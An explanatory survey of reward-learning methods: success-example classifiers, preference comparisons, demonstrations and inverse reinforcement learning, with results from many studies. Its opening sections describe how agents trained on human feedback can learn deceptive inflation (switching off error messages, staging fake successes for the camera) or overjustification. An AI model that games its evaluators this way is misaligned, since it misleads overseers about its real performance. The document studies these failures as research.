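Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In the second example, a successful installation normally prints no message. If the person takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce a long, detailed log that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting reporting on past work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

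In the first problem, *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes the person overestimate its performance more, so it appears to do better. In the second, *overjustification*, the agent corrects an underestimate but lowers the true return by doing so. Suppose the observation depends only on the state, and the policy that looks best isn't truly the best. Then, unless the best policy looks equally good, the policy that looks best provably shows at least one of these problems compared with it. This result requires the agent to maximise the learned reward, but not to intend any deception.

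Knowing exactly what the person believes would help, but it would not always be enough to identify the right reward. Suppose an installation succeeds. The log looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the person's answers depend only on the average value of the two cases. A reward of 5 for each fits the answers, but so does a very high reward for success with error messages off and a very low one for success with them on. An agent trained on this second reward function would always switch them off. In four small tests with a simulated person, the standard method never found the best policy. A version that took the person's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

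### Do success photographs have the same weakness?

Lang and colleagues analyse comparisons, but much of their argument also applies to images of success. The person who takes the original photographs has an advantage over a rater because they put the mug on the coaster themselves, so no false belief about where it is enters the data at this stage. But the camera's view is still limited. If the gripper holds a mug in the air so that it appears to the camera to stand on the coaster, the image may be almost identical to one of a real success.

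Labeling visited states as negatives, the usual repair for classifier exploitation, doesn't work well here. The classifier has to give the same score to two states that produce the same image, so adding the false success as a negative lowers the score of the real one by the same amount. The two kinds of successful installation pose the same problem, except that here the camera hides the difference from the classifier even if the person knows about it.

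When the robot asks the user questions during training, as in Singh and colleagues' method, the user has the same weakness as a rater. If the image is misleading, the user will answer "yes" and add a false success to the examples. The robot is particularly likely to show such an image because it asks about its highest-scoring states. A user who looks at the table instead of the screen avoids this error, but the classifier still needs a second camera or another sensor to learn the difference.

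### When the person is wrong about what happens next

A person can see everything in a clip and still misjudge it because they misunderstand the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure to its right. Someone who wants the robot to reach the treasure may prefer a clip in which it moves left, because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right.

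The learned reward depends on how the choice is modelled. The plain Bradley–Terry formula has no term for what comes after a clip, so it can only fit the choice with a reward for being on the left. Modelling choices as judgements of advantage, as Knox and colleagues propose, leads to a similar error if the person is assumed to know the grid. The plain formula can also produce the wrong reward when the person's beliefs are correct. A chess player may prefer clips in which their side captures the queen because this helps to win the game, but fitting the formula to these choices rewards the capture itself.

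Marklund and Van Roy add a second function $V$ for the value the person expects after the clip's last state $s_T$. The total for each clip becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The program learns $r$ and $V$ together from the choices and then trains the agent only on $r$. The person's beliefs about the future end up in $V$, so they don't distort the agent's training even if they are wrong. SP3O, the 2026 method described earlier, also adds an estimate of what follows the clip.

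To test this, they simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, while the other believed it could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same square, because $V$ then cancels and only the reward affects the choice.

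The method also works if people ignore the future and judge clips only by their total reward, because $V$ can then be zero everywhere. If people judge by advantage, the method recovers the right reward as long as they and the agent have correct beliefs about the environment. If people judge by advantage with false beliefs, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover the right reward.

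## Which method needs less human effort and less experience?

Singh and colleagues argue that learning from preferences takes far more questions and training steps than learning from examples of success. By their count, Christiano and colleagues asked people about a thousand questions and trained for tens of millions of steps, even in simulation. Singh and colleagues' robot arm learned each task from 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers and 6,200 to 25,000 steps. Stanford's course slides also say that preferences usually take more human time, but give no figures. Singh and colleagues' numbers are accurate, but the two projects used different tasks and learning algorithms, and counting questions leaves out part of the work.

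### Photographs, answers and minutes

The figure of 25 to 75 answers leaves out the 80 success photographs the arm started with on each task, and it doesn't measure time. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per comparison. Singh and colleagues didn't time their users, so the table assumes the same pace for yes-or-no answers.

| Task | Human data | Time spent answering |
|---|---|---|
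| Mug on a coaster | 80 photographs, 25 yes-or-no answers | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Cloth over a box | 80 photographs, 50 yes-or-no answers | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Book on a shelf | 80 photographs, 75 yes-or-no answers | 4 to 6 minutes |
| Simulated robots | 700 comparisons | 35 to 58 minutes |
| Atari games | 5,500 comparisons | about 5 hours |

If each photograph takes ten seconds, including rearranging the scene, 80 photographs add about 13 minutes. Each of the arm's tasks then takes 15 to 20 minutes of human work, and the simulated robots needed two to four times as much. The gap looks larger, at 9 to 28 times, if only the questions are counted. Photography could take even less time, since Singh and colleagues started with only ten success images per task in simulation.

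These figures don't include waiting time. The arm's user had to answer a question every two and a half to five minutes for between 90 minutes and four hours, and so had to stay nearby. Christiano's raters booked slots in a spreadsheet and sometimes had to wait because the server had run out of clips.

Christiano and colleagues also estimated that the comparisons for an Atari game, about 5,000 of them, cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the day of computing cost $25. They concluded that asking for even fewer comparisons would save little. This holds for a simulator, where experience is cheap, but on a real robot the number of steps matters much more than the number of comparisons.

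### Where the millions of steps come from

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest steps and then discard them. Agents that received the true reward used the same algorithms and did only slightly better on the robot tasks, so the comparisons can't account for most of the steps. The original version of VICE supports this, since it learned from success examples but was also on-policy and needed millions of steps. Singh and colleagues reduced the number of steps with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from each stored step many times.

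A step also lasts a different length of time in the two projects. Christiano's simulated robots took 10 to 40 steps per second, while Singh's arm took fewer than two. Ten million steps in the simulator are 70 to 280 hours of behaviour, compared with 1.5 to 4 hours for the arm. The simulated robots thus used at least 400 times as many steps, but between about 17 and 190 times as many hours. That is still a large difference, and a real robot could hardly practise for 280 hours to learn one task.

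The tasks hardly overlap either. Most of Christiano's robots had to run, hop or balance, and a robot can't learn to run from photographs of a finished state. Reacher, in which an arm must bring its tip to a dot, is the closest to Singh's tasks. But Singh's arm learned from camera images, which is usually harder than learning from a simulator's list of positions and speeds, so the comparison isn't unfair in every respect.

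Singh and colleagues showed that learning from success examples takes little human effort and experience when the algorithm is off-policy. To show that learning from comparisons takes a lot of both, they would have had to run the same algorithm on the same robot arm with comparisons instead of photographs.

### Questions at the start of training

Singh's other objection is that early clips may all be equally bad, which makes them hard to compare. Christiano's instructions to raters support this. The instructions for the pendulum task include a warning about "a lot of ties" where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tell" answers where it was off the screen.

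Yes-or-no questions about success have a similar problem, because an untrained robot almost never succeeds and nearly every answer is "no". The average information in an answer, measured in bits, is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible answer. If one state in a hundred is a success, a yes-or-no answer about a random state carries 0.08 bits. If half of all comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, a comparison carries 1.5 bits. Even with 98% ties it carries 0.16 bits. By this measure, early comparisons tell the agent more than early success questions. The formula assumes that the answers mean something, though. A rater who picks at random between two hopeless clips supplies a full bit and teaches the agent nothing.

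In VICE-RAQ, only a "yes" changes the training data, so any question asked before the arm first succeeds is wasted. Singh and colleagues asked at fixed intervals from early in training, and starting later would probably have needed fewer questions.

Wasted questions did the arm little harm because it also had the photographs. A success photograph shows a state that the robot might need hours to find by itself, whereas a comparison only ranks things the robot has already done. If the arm hasn't touched the mug in any clip, a hundred comparisons may teach it to keep its gripper near the mug, but not that the mug belongs on the coaster. For tasks with a recognisable end state, this is a better reason to use success examples than the number of questions asked.

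Christiano and colleagues had no photographs to start from, so they collected many of their comparisons early. For the Atari agents, they began with 500 comparisons between clips of an untrained policy and trained the reward model on these for 200 passes before the agents started learning. This reduced the risk that an agent would settle irreversibly into a bad policy.

### Reusing experience with preferences

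Off-policy learning is harder when the reward keeps changing, because the rewards stored with old experience go out of date. Singh's method recalculates the reward with the latest classifier each time it samples a stored step. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which learns from preferences, similarly recalculates the rewards for all stored experience whenever its reward model changes, so behaviour from early in training remains useful.

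PEBBLE also deals with the shortage of informative early clips. Before anyone compares clips, the agent practises with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips then show varied behaviour, so the person has different behaviours to choose between.

With PEBBLE, Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano's experiment used 900. At three to five seconds each, 50 comparisons take two and a half to four minutes, about as long as Singh's users spent answering questions. With Preference Transformer, the later method whose reward model reads the whole clip, Hopper learned the harder double rotation from 300 comparisons.

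PEBBLE needs a lot of experience on some tasks. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, it had not learned to pick up a block after 32 times as many steps as the longest of Singh's robot runs. Better algorithms have removed much of the difference in human time, at least for some behaviours, but success examples still have the stronger record on real robots with little time to practise.

### Answers from a model

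The number of questions matters much less if a program answers them. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows a vision-language model two images of a scene and asks which is closer to a goal described in words. A reward model then learns from the answers in the usual way. The method uses comparisons because scores for single images can be noisy and inconsistent, and it trained better policies than direct scoring did. Stanford's slides describe the same approach for language models, in which one model judges which of two responses is less harmful.

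This is evidence for comparisons over scores, but a yes-or-no judgement of success is different from a score. Judging whether a mug is on a coaster doesn't require a consistent scale from 0 to 1, but the model must still put the boundary between success and failure in the right place, and agents exploit mistaken "yes" judgements. Comparisons need no boundary, but they become unreliable when both images show similar failures.

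Results from 2026 don't settle which method works better. In Katkuri and colleagues' experiments, which didn't include success judgements, comparisons by GPT-5.6 Luna matched the true reward on only one of three tasks. Robometer's rule-based comparisons don't require asking a model about each pair, but they do require runs that somebody has already recorded and labelled.

### What a single answer rules out

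A count of questions also leaves out how much each answer reveals. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by how many possible rewards each one rules out. A person gives a correction by supplying a better version of what the agent did, and an emergency stop by halting the agent partway through.

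They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights $w$, and that the person never makes a mistake. If $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along a run $\xi$, counting later steps for less, then a preference for run $\xi^+$ over run $\xi^-$ means that

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0$$

Suppose the features are white and grey floor cells. One run crosses three white cells and one grey cell, and another crosses one white and two grey. If we ignore the discount, a preference for the first run rules out all weights except those where twice the weight of a white cell is at least the weight of a grey one.

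A comparison, a correction or a stop gives one such inequality. A demonstration gives many, because at every step the person's action must be at least as good as each alternative. With four possible actions, a ten-step demonstration gives up to 30 inequalities, although many may overlap.

In a small grid world, a single demonstration left only a narrow range of possible reward weights, and more demonstrations changed little. Comparisons started with a wide range but narrowed it to about the same as demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops still left a wide range after 20. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smallest range, and Larian and colleagues prove that this holds more generally under mild conditions. Comparisons can rank any two runs, including two bad ones, while demonstrations only show that the best run beats the others from the same starting point.

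The budget favours demonstrations because it counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each. Steering a robot through a task once can easily take 60 to 100 seconds, which is enough time for 20 comparisons at Christiano's pace.

The choice of questions also mattered. In a second set of experiments, a program that knew the true reward taught agents in grid layouts. It first chose the layouts that would rule out the most weights, then the most useful queries within them. On ten new layouts, the agents chose almost perfectly with any of the four kinds of feedback, but they did worse when taught with the same number of random queries. In a world with lava, agents learned less from random comparisons than from random stops, because two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched the lava, whereas people stop an agent just before it touches the lava.

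Using several layouts helps because a single layout may not reveal every part of the reward. If every route crosses the same number of grey cells, for example, feedback can't show how a grey cell affects the reward. A real teacher can't choose queries as well as this program did, because the program used the true reward, and a teacher who could write that down wouldn't need to teach it.

### Equal numbers of answers

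*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including running robots and driving tasks. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. Programs generated all the feedback, 10,000 items of each kind. Most items were clips of up to 50 steps.

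Several kinds of feedback worked about equally well, and in three environments some matched the expert policies. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did better on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. On Swimmer and Ant, all the learned rewards did much worse than the true reward.

A description here is a score for a typical state and action. The program produced these by sorting similar recorded steps into 10,000 groups and giving each group its average true reward. Descriptions are the closest that Metz and colleagues come to success examples. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an interface for collecting different kinds of feedback, suggests that a goal state could count as descriptive feedback. But a success example identifies only a good end state, while these descriptions give the approximate reward throughout the environment. The strong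 results with descriptions are therefore little evidence of how well photographs of finished tasks would work.

The feedback was also far more than most people would supply. At Christiano's pace, 10,000 comparisons take 8 to 14 hours, and 10,000 demonstrations would take much longer.

*MAVRL* works with much less feedback. It combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals by looking for one reward that explains them all. In one test on a ten-by-ten grid, it learned rewards from 2 demonstrations, 256 comparisons or 128 ratings. Each rating put a short run into one of five classes, and the ratings reliably located the goal. Ratings are similar to success examples, but the agent has to reach a good state before anyone can rate it.

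The next table shows how well policies did when every method was allowed the same number of pieces of feedback. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. The tasks are to swing up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), balance a pole (CartPole), and land a spacecraft (LunarLander).

| Task | Budget | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
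|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 64 | 59 | 45 | 62 | 17 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 64 | 70 | 61 | 65 | 15 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 64 | 75 | 45 | 59 | 42 | 46 |
| Acrobot | 64 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CartPole | 64 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 256 | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 112 |

No kind of feedback does best in every environment. Acrobot and CartPole are too easy to reveal differences between them. Demonstrations do far better than the others on LunarLander, and comparisons do best on the grid with a trap. On the other two grids, standard errors are around 10 points, and many of the differences are no larger than the uncertainty. In a separate experiment on the cliff grid, training with the same number of ratings gave a score of 41 instead of 62, so the exact figures are only a rough guide.

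The budget again counts a demonstration as no more work than a rating. MAVRL limits demonstrations to about 16 on the grids and 32 elsewhere, because more add little. But even demonstrating 32 landings takes a person much longer than giving 32 ratings.

### Does mixing help?

All four kinds of feedback together scored between 95 and 100 on the three grids when each had its own budget, but between 46 and 62 when they shared a budget of 64. Much of the apparent benefit of combining them therefore came from having more feedback. Some pairs did well even on the shared budget. Demonstrations and ratings together scored 99 on the cliff grid and 88 on the sparse one, better than either alone. This makes sense if ratings locate the goal and demonstrations show a way to reach it.

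Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, developed LEOPARD, a method that turns demonstrations into comparisons. It assumes that a good demonstration $\tau$ is better than every run $\tau_k$ the agent has produced. Leaving out a factor for how reliable the feedback is, the probability of choosing the demonstration from among them is

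$$\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+\sum_k e^{R(\tau_k)}}$$

where $R$ is a run's total predicted reward. This is the first choice in a Plackett–Luce ranking. One demonstration can be compared with hundreds of the agent's runs without any more human work. Bad demonstrations work the other way round, with the agent's runs ranked above them.

The table shows final scores in four simulated tasks, averaged over 16 runs, with standard errors in parentheses. Programs supplied all the feedback. The mixture used half as many comparisons as the tests with only comparisons, and half as many demonstrations as the tests with only demonstrations.

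| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | LunarLander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 (574) | −252 (2) | −163 (20) | 1,510 (491) |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 (555) | 580 (199) | −34 (26) | 3,000 (390) |
| Half of each | 5,650 (386) | 670 (116) | −140 (50) | 2,630 (322) |

The mixture was never the worst choice, but its leads on HalfCheetah and Cliff Walking are within the uncertainty. Adding bad demonstrations to good ones gave the highest score on Cliff Walking, 883, but scored much lower than good demonstrations alone on HalfCheetah and Ant.

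In Cliff Walking, the agent loses a point per step, for up to 250 steps, until it reaches the goal, and loses far more if it falls off the cliff. A score of −252 is about what it would get by avoiding the cliff but never reaching the goal. The simulated judge preferred clips that were closer to the goal, but this wasn't enough to get the agent there. A demonstration shows the agent where the goal is, as a success photograph would. The demonstration results look somewhat better than they should, because Brown and colleagues removed 3 of the 16 runs with demonstrations and 2 with the mixture for extremely low scores.

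Brown and colleagues chose amounts of each kind of feedback that gave moderately good results, so the table doesn't show which kind takes less human effort. LEOPARD, which learns from both kinds throughout training, scored 5,650 on HalfCheetah. The usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards reached at most 1,540 with the same kinds of feedback. Learning from both throughout training seems to make better use of people's feedback.

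Combining types of feedback can also protect against one bad source. In two of MAVRL's grids, the simulated people gave much noisier feedback than the method expected. The combined method kept at least 90% of its score when only the comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier, but just 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were. A few careless demonstrations could therefore do more damage than many careless answers.

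## When is inverse reinforcement learning the better choice?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the better choice when the steps of a task themselves matter, or when the agent is unlikely to find them by trial and error. IRL learns a reward from demonstrations, which take longer to give than photographs or comparisons but record every step.

### One run out of all the possible ones

*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which dates from 2008, treats a demonstration as a choice, much as the Bradley–Terry model treats a comparison. The difference is that the person chooses from every run that could have happened. In the form that Yu and colleagues give in their survey, the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

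$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the run, and $Z$ is the sum of $\exp R$ over all possible runs. Suppose a robot can carry a mug to its coaster by three routes, with total rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The formula predicts that a person will demonstrate them 84%, 11% and 4% of the time. Learning starts from the recorded demonstrations and searches for the reward that makes them most probable. If the person takes one route nine times and another once, the best-fitting reward gives the first route a total 2.2 higher than the second's, because $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.

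If the reward only had to make the demonstrations optimal, a reward of zero everywhere would work, since every route would be equally good. Under the formula, this reward fits the demonstrations badly because it predicts that the person picks routes at random.

The difficulty is $Z$. A task with ten two-way choices has 1,024 possible runs, one with twenty has over a million, and a robot arm has infinitely many. Fortunately, training only needs the direction in which to change the reward. For a reward $r_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, that direction is

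$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The first term raises the reward for steps in the demonstrations. The second lowers it for steps that the current reward would lead to. An agent training on the current reward can supply those steps as negative examples, so the agent and the reward are trained in a loop.

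### The classifier loop with every step as a positive

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds an imitation method, GAIL, on this loop. Stanford's slides present GAIL as the goal-classifier method, except that the positive examples are all the state–action pairs in the demonstrations instead of a set of success states.

The agent's target is the expert's *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

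$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

Two different policies can't have the same occupancy measure, so an agent that matches the expert's measure exactly has copied the expert's policy.

The classifier lowers the score of a state that the agent visits too often, which is a problem with success examples but useful with full demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration has ten phases of equal length. If the agent never leaves the first phase, the best classifier gives that phase a score of $0.1/(0.1+1)$, or about 0.09, and gives the other phases scores close to 1. The scores all settle at 0.5 only when the agent divides its time as the expert does. The agent therefore can't collect a high reward by stopping halfway.

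The main alternative to GAIL is behavioural cloning, which copies recorded actions directly. With cloning, small mistakes add up. A policy with a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step gets through 200 steps without a mistake only 13% of the time, and after a mistake it may be in a state that no demonstration covers. On nine simulated tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried, while cloning never got above 60%. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed less data than GAIL.

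However, GAIL had to practice in the environment for about as many steps as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. The experts were trained policies rather than people, so these results don't show how well GAIL handles the habits and hesitations in human demonstrations.

### When the environment changes

A designer who only wants a copy of the expert's policy doesn't need to keep a reward. GAIL doesn't leave a usable one, because its classifier outputs 0.5 for everything once the agent has succeeded. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) developed a version called AIRL that does. The policy $\pi$ has its own term in AIRL's classifier, $D=\exp f/(\exp f+\pi)$, so $f$ is still informative when $D$ is 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues adapted this classifier for VICE a year later, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe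 AIRL and VICE as the same algorithm with different data.

Demonstrations still leave the reward ambiguous. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so we can't tell from demonstrations of that policy whether the reward includes shaping. In its simple form, AIRL learns the expert's advantage, which scores each action against the best one available. Using the advantage as a reward works well in the original environment but can fail in another. Suppose the expert always goes left around a wall, and somebody then moves the wall so only the right-hand route is open. A reward based on the old advantage still favours turning left.

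AIRL's remedy is to split $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The term $g$ depends only on the state, and $h$ is a potential that can absorb the shaping. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and actions have deterministic outcomes, then under a mild condition on how states connect, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. As with fixed-length comparisons, that constant can still matter if the agent can end the episode.

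Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by changing the environment after learning the reward. When they moved a wall in a maze, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. They also trained a four-legged ant to run, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. An ant that trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. The policy that GAIL copied scored −59 and didn't move forward, while training on the true reward gave 316. AIRL's reward was far from perfect, but unlike the copied gait, it captured the goal of moving forward.

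When the environment stayed the same after training, learning a reward brought no benefit over imitating the expert directly. On the ordinary ant, AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL 1,359, against 1,538 for the expert. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On HalfCheetah, it reduced AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

### How good does the demonstrator have to be?

AIRL assumes that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. The maximum-entropy formula allows for random slips, because it gives worse runs a small probability instead of none, but it doesn't allow for habits. If the person steering the arm always pauses before a grasp to check the camera picture, every demonstration contains the pause, and the best explanation is that pausing earns reward. GAIL has the same weakness, and *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that GAIL learns a non-optimal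 policy from non-optimal demonstrations.

The demonstrator's body and reactions also have to be similar enough to the agent's. This can be a problem even when a person controls the robot directly. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, point out that a neural network takes time to calculate each action, so the best actions for the network differ from the best actions for a person at the controls. Matching the person's actions may be impossible or may produce a worse policy. Matching only the states avoids part of the problem.

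IRL is therefore most attractive when someone with a body like the agent's can already do the task well and the designer cares how it is done. Demonstrations also help with exploration. In the ten-choice task, for example, a single demonstration contains all ten right choices.

### Learning to move from recordings

Walking and running meet all of these conditions. They have no target state, people are good at them, and a humanoid character has a roughly human body. Motion capture also makes demonstrations easy to collect, because an actor only has to walk around a studio rather than steer a robot.

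Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, used such recordings to train simulated characters. The name stands for adversarial motion priors. The reward has two parts with equal weight:

$$r=0.5\,r_{\text{task}}+0.5\,r_{\text{style}}$$

The task reward is a short formula written by hand, for example for moving in a given direction at a given speed. The style reward comes from a classifier like GAIL's. Motion capture doesn't record the forces in an actor's muscles, so the classifier receives two consecutive states instead of a state and an action. It learns to output $D=1$ for recorded movement and $D=-1$ for the character's own, and the style reward is

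$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

The reward is 1 for movement that the classifier classifies as recorded, 0.75 when its output is 0, meaning undecided, and 0 for movement that is obviously the character's.

The largest dataset contained 434 seconds of motion in 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running. Nobody had to label the clips or choose which one the character should imitate. The trained character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, and it leaned into turns. It scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 for following the requested direction and speed. With only the walking clips, the score fell to 0.46, because the character kept walking when the task required running. With only the running clips, it was 0.63. The demonstrations thus limited what the character would do, even when the task reward favoured other behaviour.

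Within those limits, the character could combine movements. From separate clips of walking and punching, it learned to walk up to a target and hit it, though no clip showed the whole sequence. A single 18-second clip of a zombie's shuffle changed how the character walked, with the task reward left as it was. Describing that shuffle in a formula would be much harder than supplying the clip.

The savings are all in human time. Each policy needed 100 to 300 million steps, or roughly 900 to 2,800 hours of movement at 30 steps per second. That is practical in a simulator but not on a single physical robot.

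Peng and colleagues also found evidence that poses alone don't define a movement. When they removed velocities from the classifier's input, a character that should have rolled across the ground sometimes held a fixed pose there instead, even though the classifier still received pairs of consecutive poses.

### Inferring a reward or tracking a recording

*Motion tracking* uses motion data without inferring a reward. A person writes the reward by hand, as a formula for how closely the character's joints match the recording at the same moment. Because the recording supplies a target for every time step, there is no need to infer what the actor was trying to do. The next table compares motion tracking with AMP on single recordings, using the average distance between the character's joints and the actor's. Peng and colleagues aligned the two movements in time before measuring this distance, since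 AMP's character can move at a different pace from the actor.

| Movement | Length of recording | Error with tracking | Error with AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.3 s | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Run | 0.8 s | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Backflip | 1.75 s | 7.6 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Side flip | 2.44 s | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Front flip | 1.65 s | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |

Tracking matched the recording more closely on 18 of the 20 movements tested and generally learned faster. On the front flip, AMP's character tended to shuffle forwards without flipping, which kept it from falling. A tracking system can prevent this by ending the attempt as soon as the character strays too far from the recording, but AMP can't, because it has no fixed moment of the recording to compare the character with.

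Tracking is the better tool for one known movement. It is less suitable when a character has many recordings and a task that none of them quite fits, because it then needs a planner to decide which recording to follow at each moment, and building that planner can take a lot of work. AMP's classifier only checks whether movement resembles the recordings in general, so the character can choose among them or depart from them. The drawback of this freedom is that AMP tends to imitate only a few of the clips when the dataset is large and varied.

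Whether a person can demonstrate a backflip also depends on the body that has to perform it. Nobody can demonstrate one for Hopper, but a gymnast can demonstrate one for a humanoid, and less than two seconds of recording can then replace the 900 comparisons used for Hopper.

### When demonstrations are hard to get

Demonstrations are sometimes possible even for an unusual body. Peng and colleagues' collection of clips includes animators' work as well as motion capture, and a simulated Tyrannosaurus learned to walk from about ten seconds of footage. But an animator has to know what the whole movement should look like, so animators can't demonstrate a machine's best gait if nobody has imagined it.

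In manipulation, by contrast, people know exactly how to do a task such as hanging up a cloth, but they have to demonstrate it through a controller. Sharma and colleagues used an Xbox controller to collect 100 demonstrations for each task, half showing how to do it and half how to undo it. At 60 to 100 seconds each, that would take two to three hours, compared with the 15 to 20 minutes of human work estimated for Singh and colleagues' tasks.

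### Doing better than the demonstrator

A method that matches the demonstrator's behaviour isn't trained to improve on it. Suppose a person gets a robot to walk one metre before it falls, then two, then three. GAIL would copy all three runs equally. If the person also ranks the runs, a reward for distance fits the ranking, and that reward is higher for four metres than for three.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method based on this idea, called T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). T-REX fits a reward to ranked demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to pairs of demonstrations instead of short clips of the agent's behaviour. On Atari games and simulated robots, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A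 few ranked demonstrations also provide many comparisons, since $m$ demonstrations yield $(m^2-m)/2$ pairs, or 435 for 30 demonstrations.

In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) applied T-REX to a surgical robot that separates tissue with an electrically heated tool. The learned reward led to results 64% better than imitation on one simulated task and 45% better on another. On real beef muscle, the robot succeeded in five of seven trials. The simulated demonstrations came from a program that chose many of its movements at random, which puts any method that copies them at a disadvantage. The program also ranked them using the true reward, so the simulations don't test how well a surgeon's rankings would work.

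Extrapolation can go wrong too, as it did with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments. T-REX works when the trend from worse to better demonstrations continues in the direction the person wants.

Another way to outperform the demonstrator is to collect both demonstrations and comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate human players, then trained it on a reward learned from comparisons. The demonstrations helped the agent reach parts of a game that it might never have reached alone, and with the comparisons it could surpass the players. The agent did better than pure imitation in seven of nine games and exceeded human performance in two, without access to the score.

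### Using only the end of a demonstration

A designer who already has demonstrations can also keep only the final frames of each one as success examples. Two experiments show why this can be better than using every frame.

Recursive classification failed in a test that used states from whole expert demonstrations, because it treats every example as a state in which the task is finished. In a demonstration of opening a drawer, for example, the drawer is still closed in most of the states. GAIL can use the same states because it is trained to match how often each one occurs, and doesn't treat any of them as the end of the task.

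The imitation method SQIL showed the same pattern, even though it was designed for states from full demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that SQIL may be a method for learning from success examples. More frames made the data worse, so the designer has to cut each recording at the point where the task is done.

Sharma and colleagues trained a VICE classifier for a real robot arm, using the last few frames of 50 demonstrations as success examples. They chose VICE over GAIL because a person's actions differ from a network's, and because VICE lets the robot reach the end state in its own way. A second policy undid the task after each attempt so that the robot could practise again, and its classifier used the demonstrations' earlier frames as positive examples.

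The table compares the trained policies with behavioural cloning from the same 50 demonstrations. Each figure is the success rate over 50 trials for the best saved version of the policy.

| Task | Cloning | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, unfamiliar starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
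| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

The cube task shows the advantage of end states most clearly. The demonstrations all started from a narrow range of positions, so the recorded movements helped little when the cube lay somewhere else. A raised cube is a success wherever it started, so the final frames gave the robot a valid goal while it practised from new positions. The robot also learned to try again when it failed to grasp the cloth, whereas the cloned policy often continued the memorised movement.

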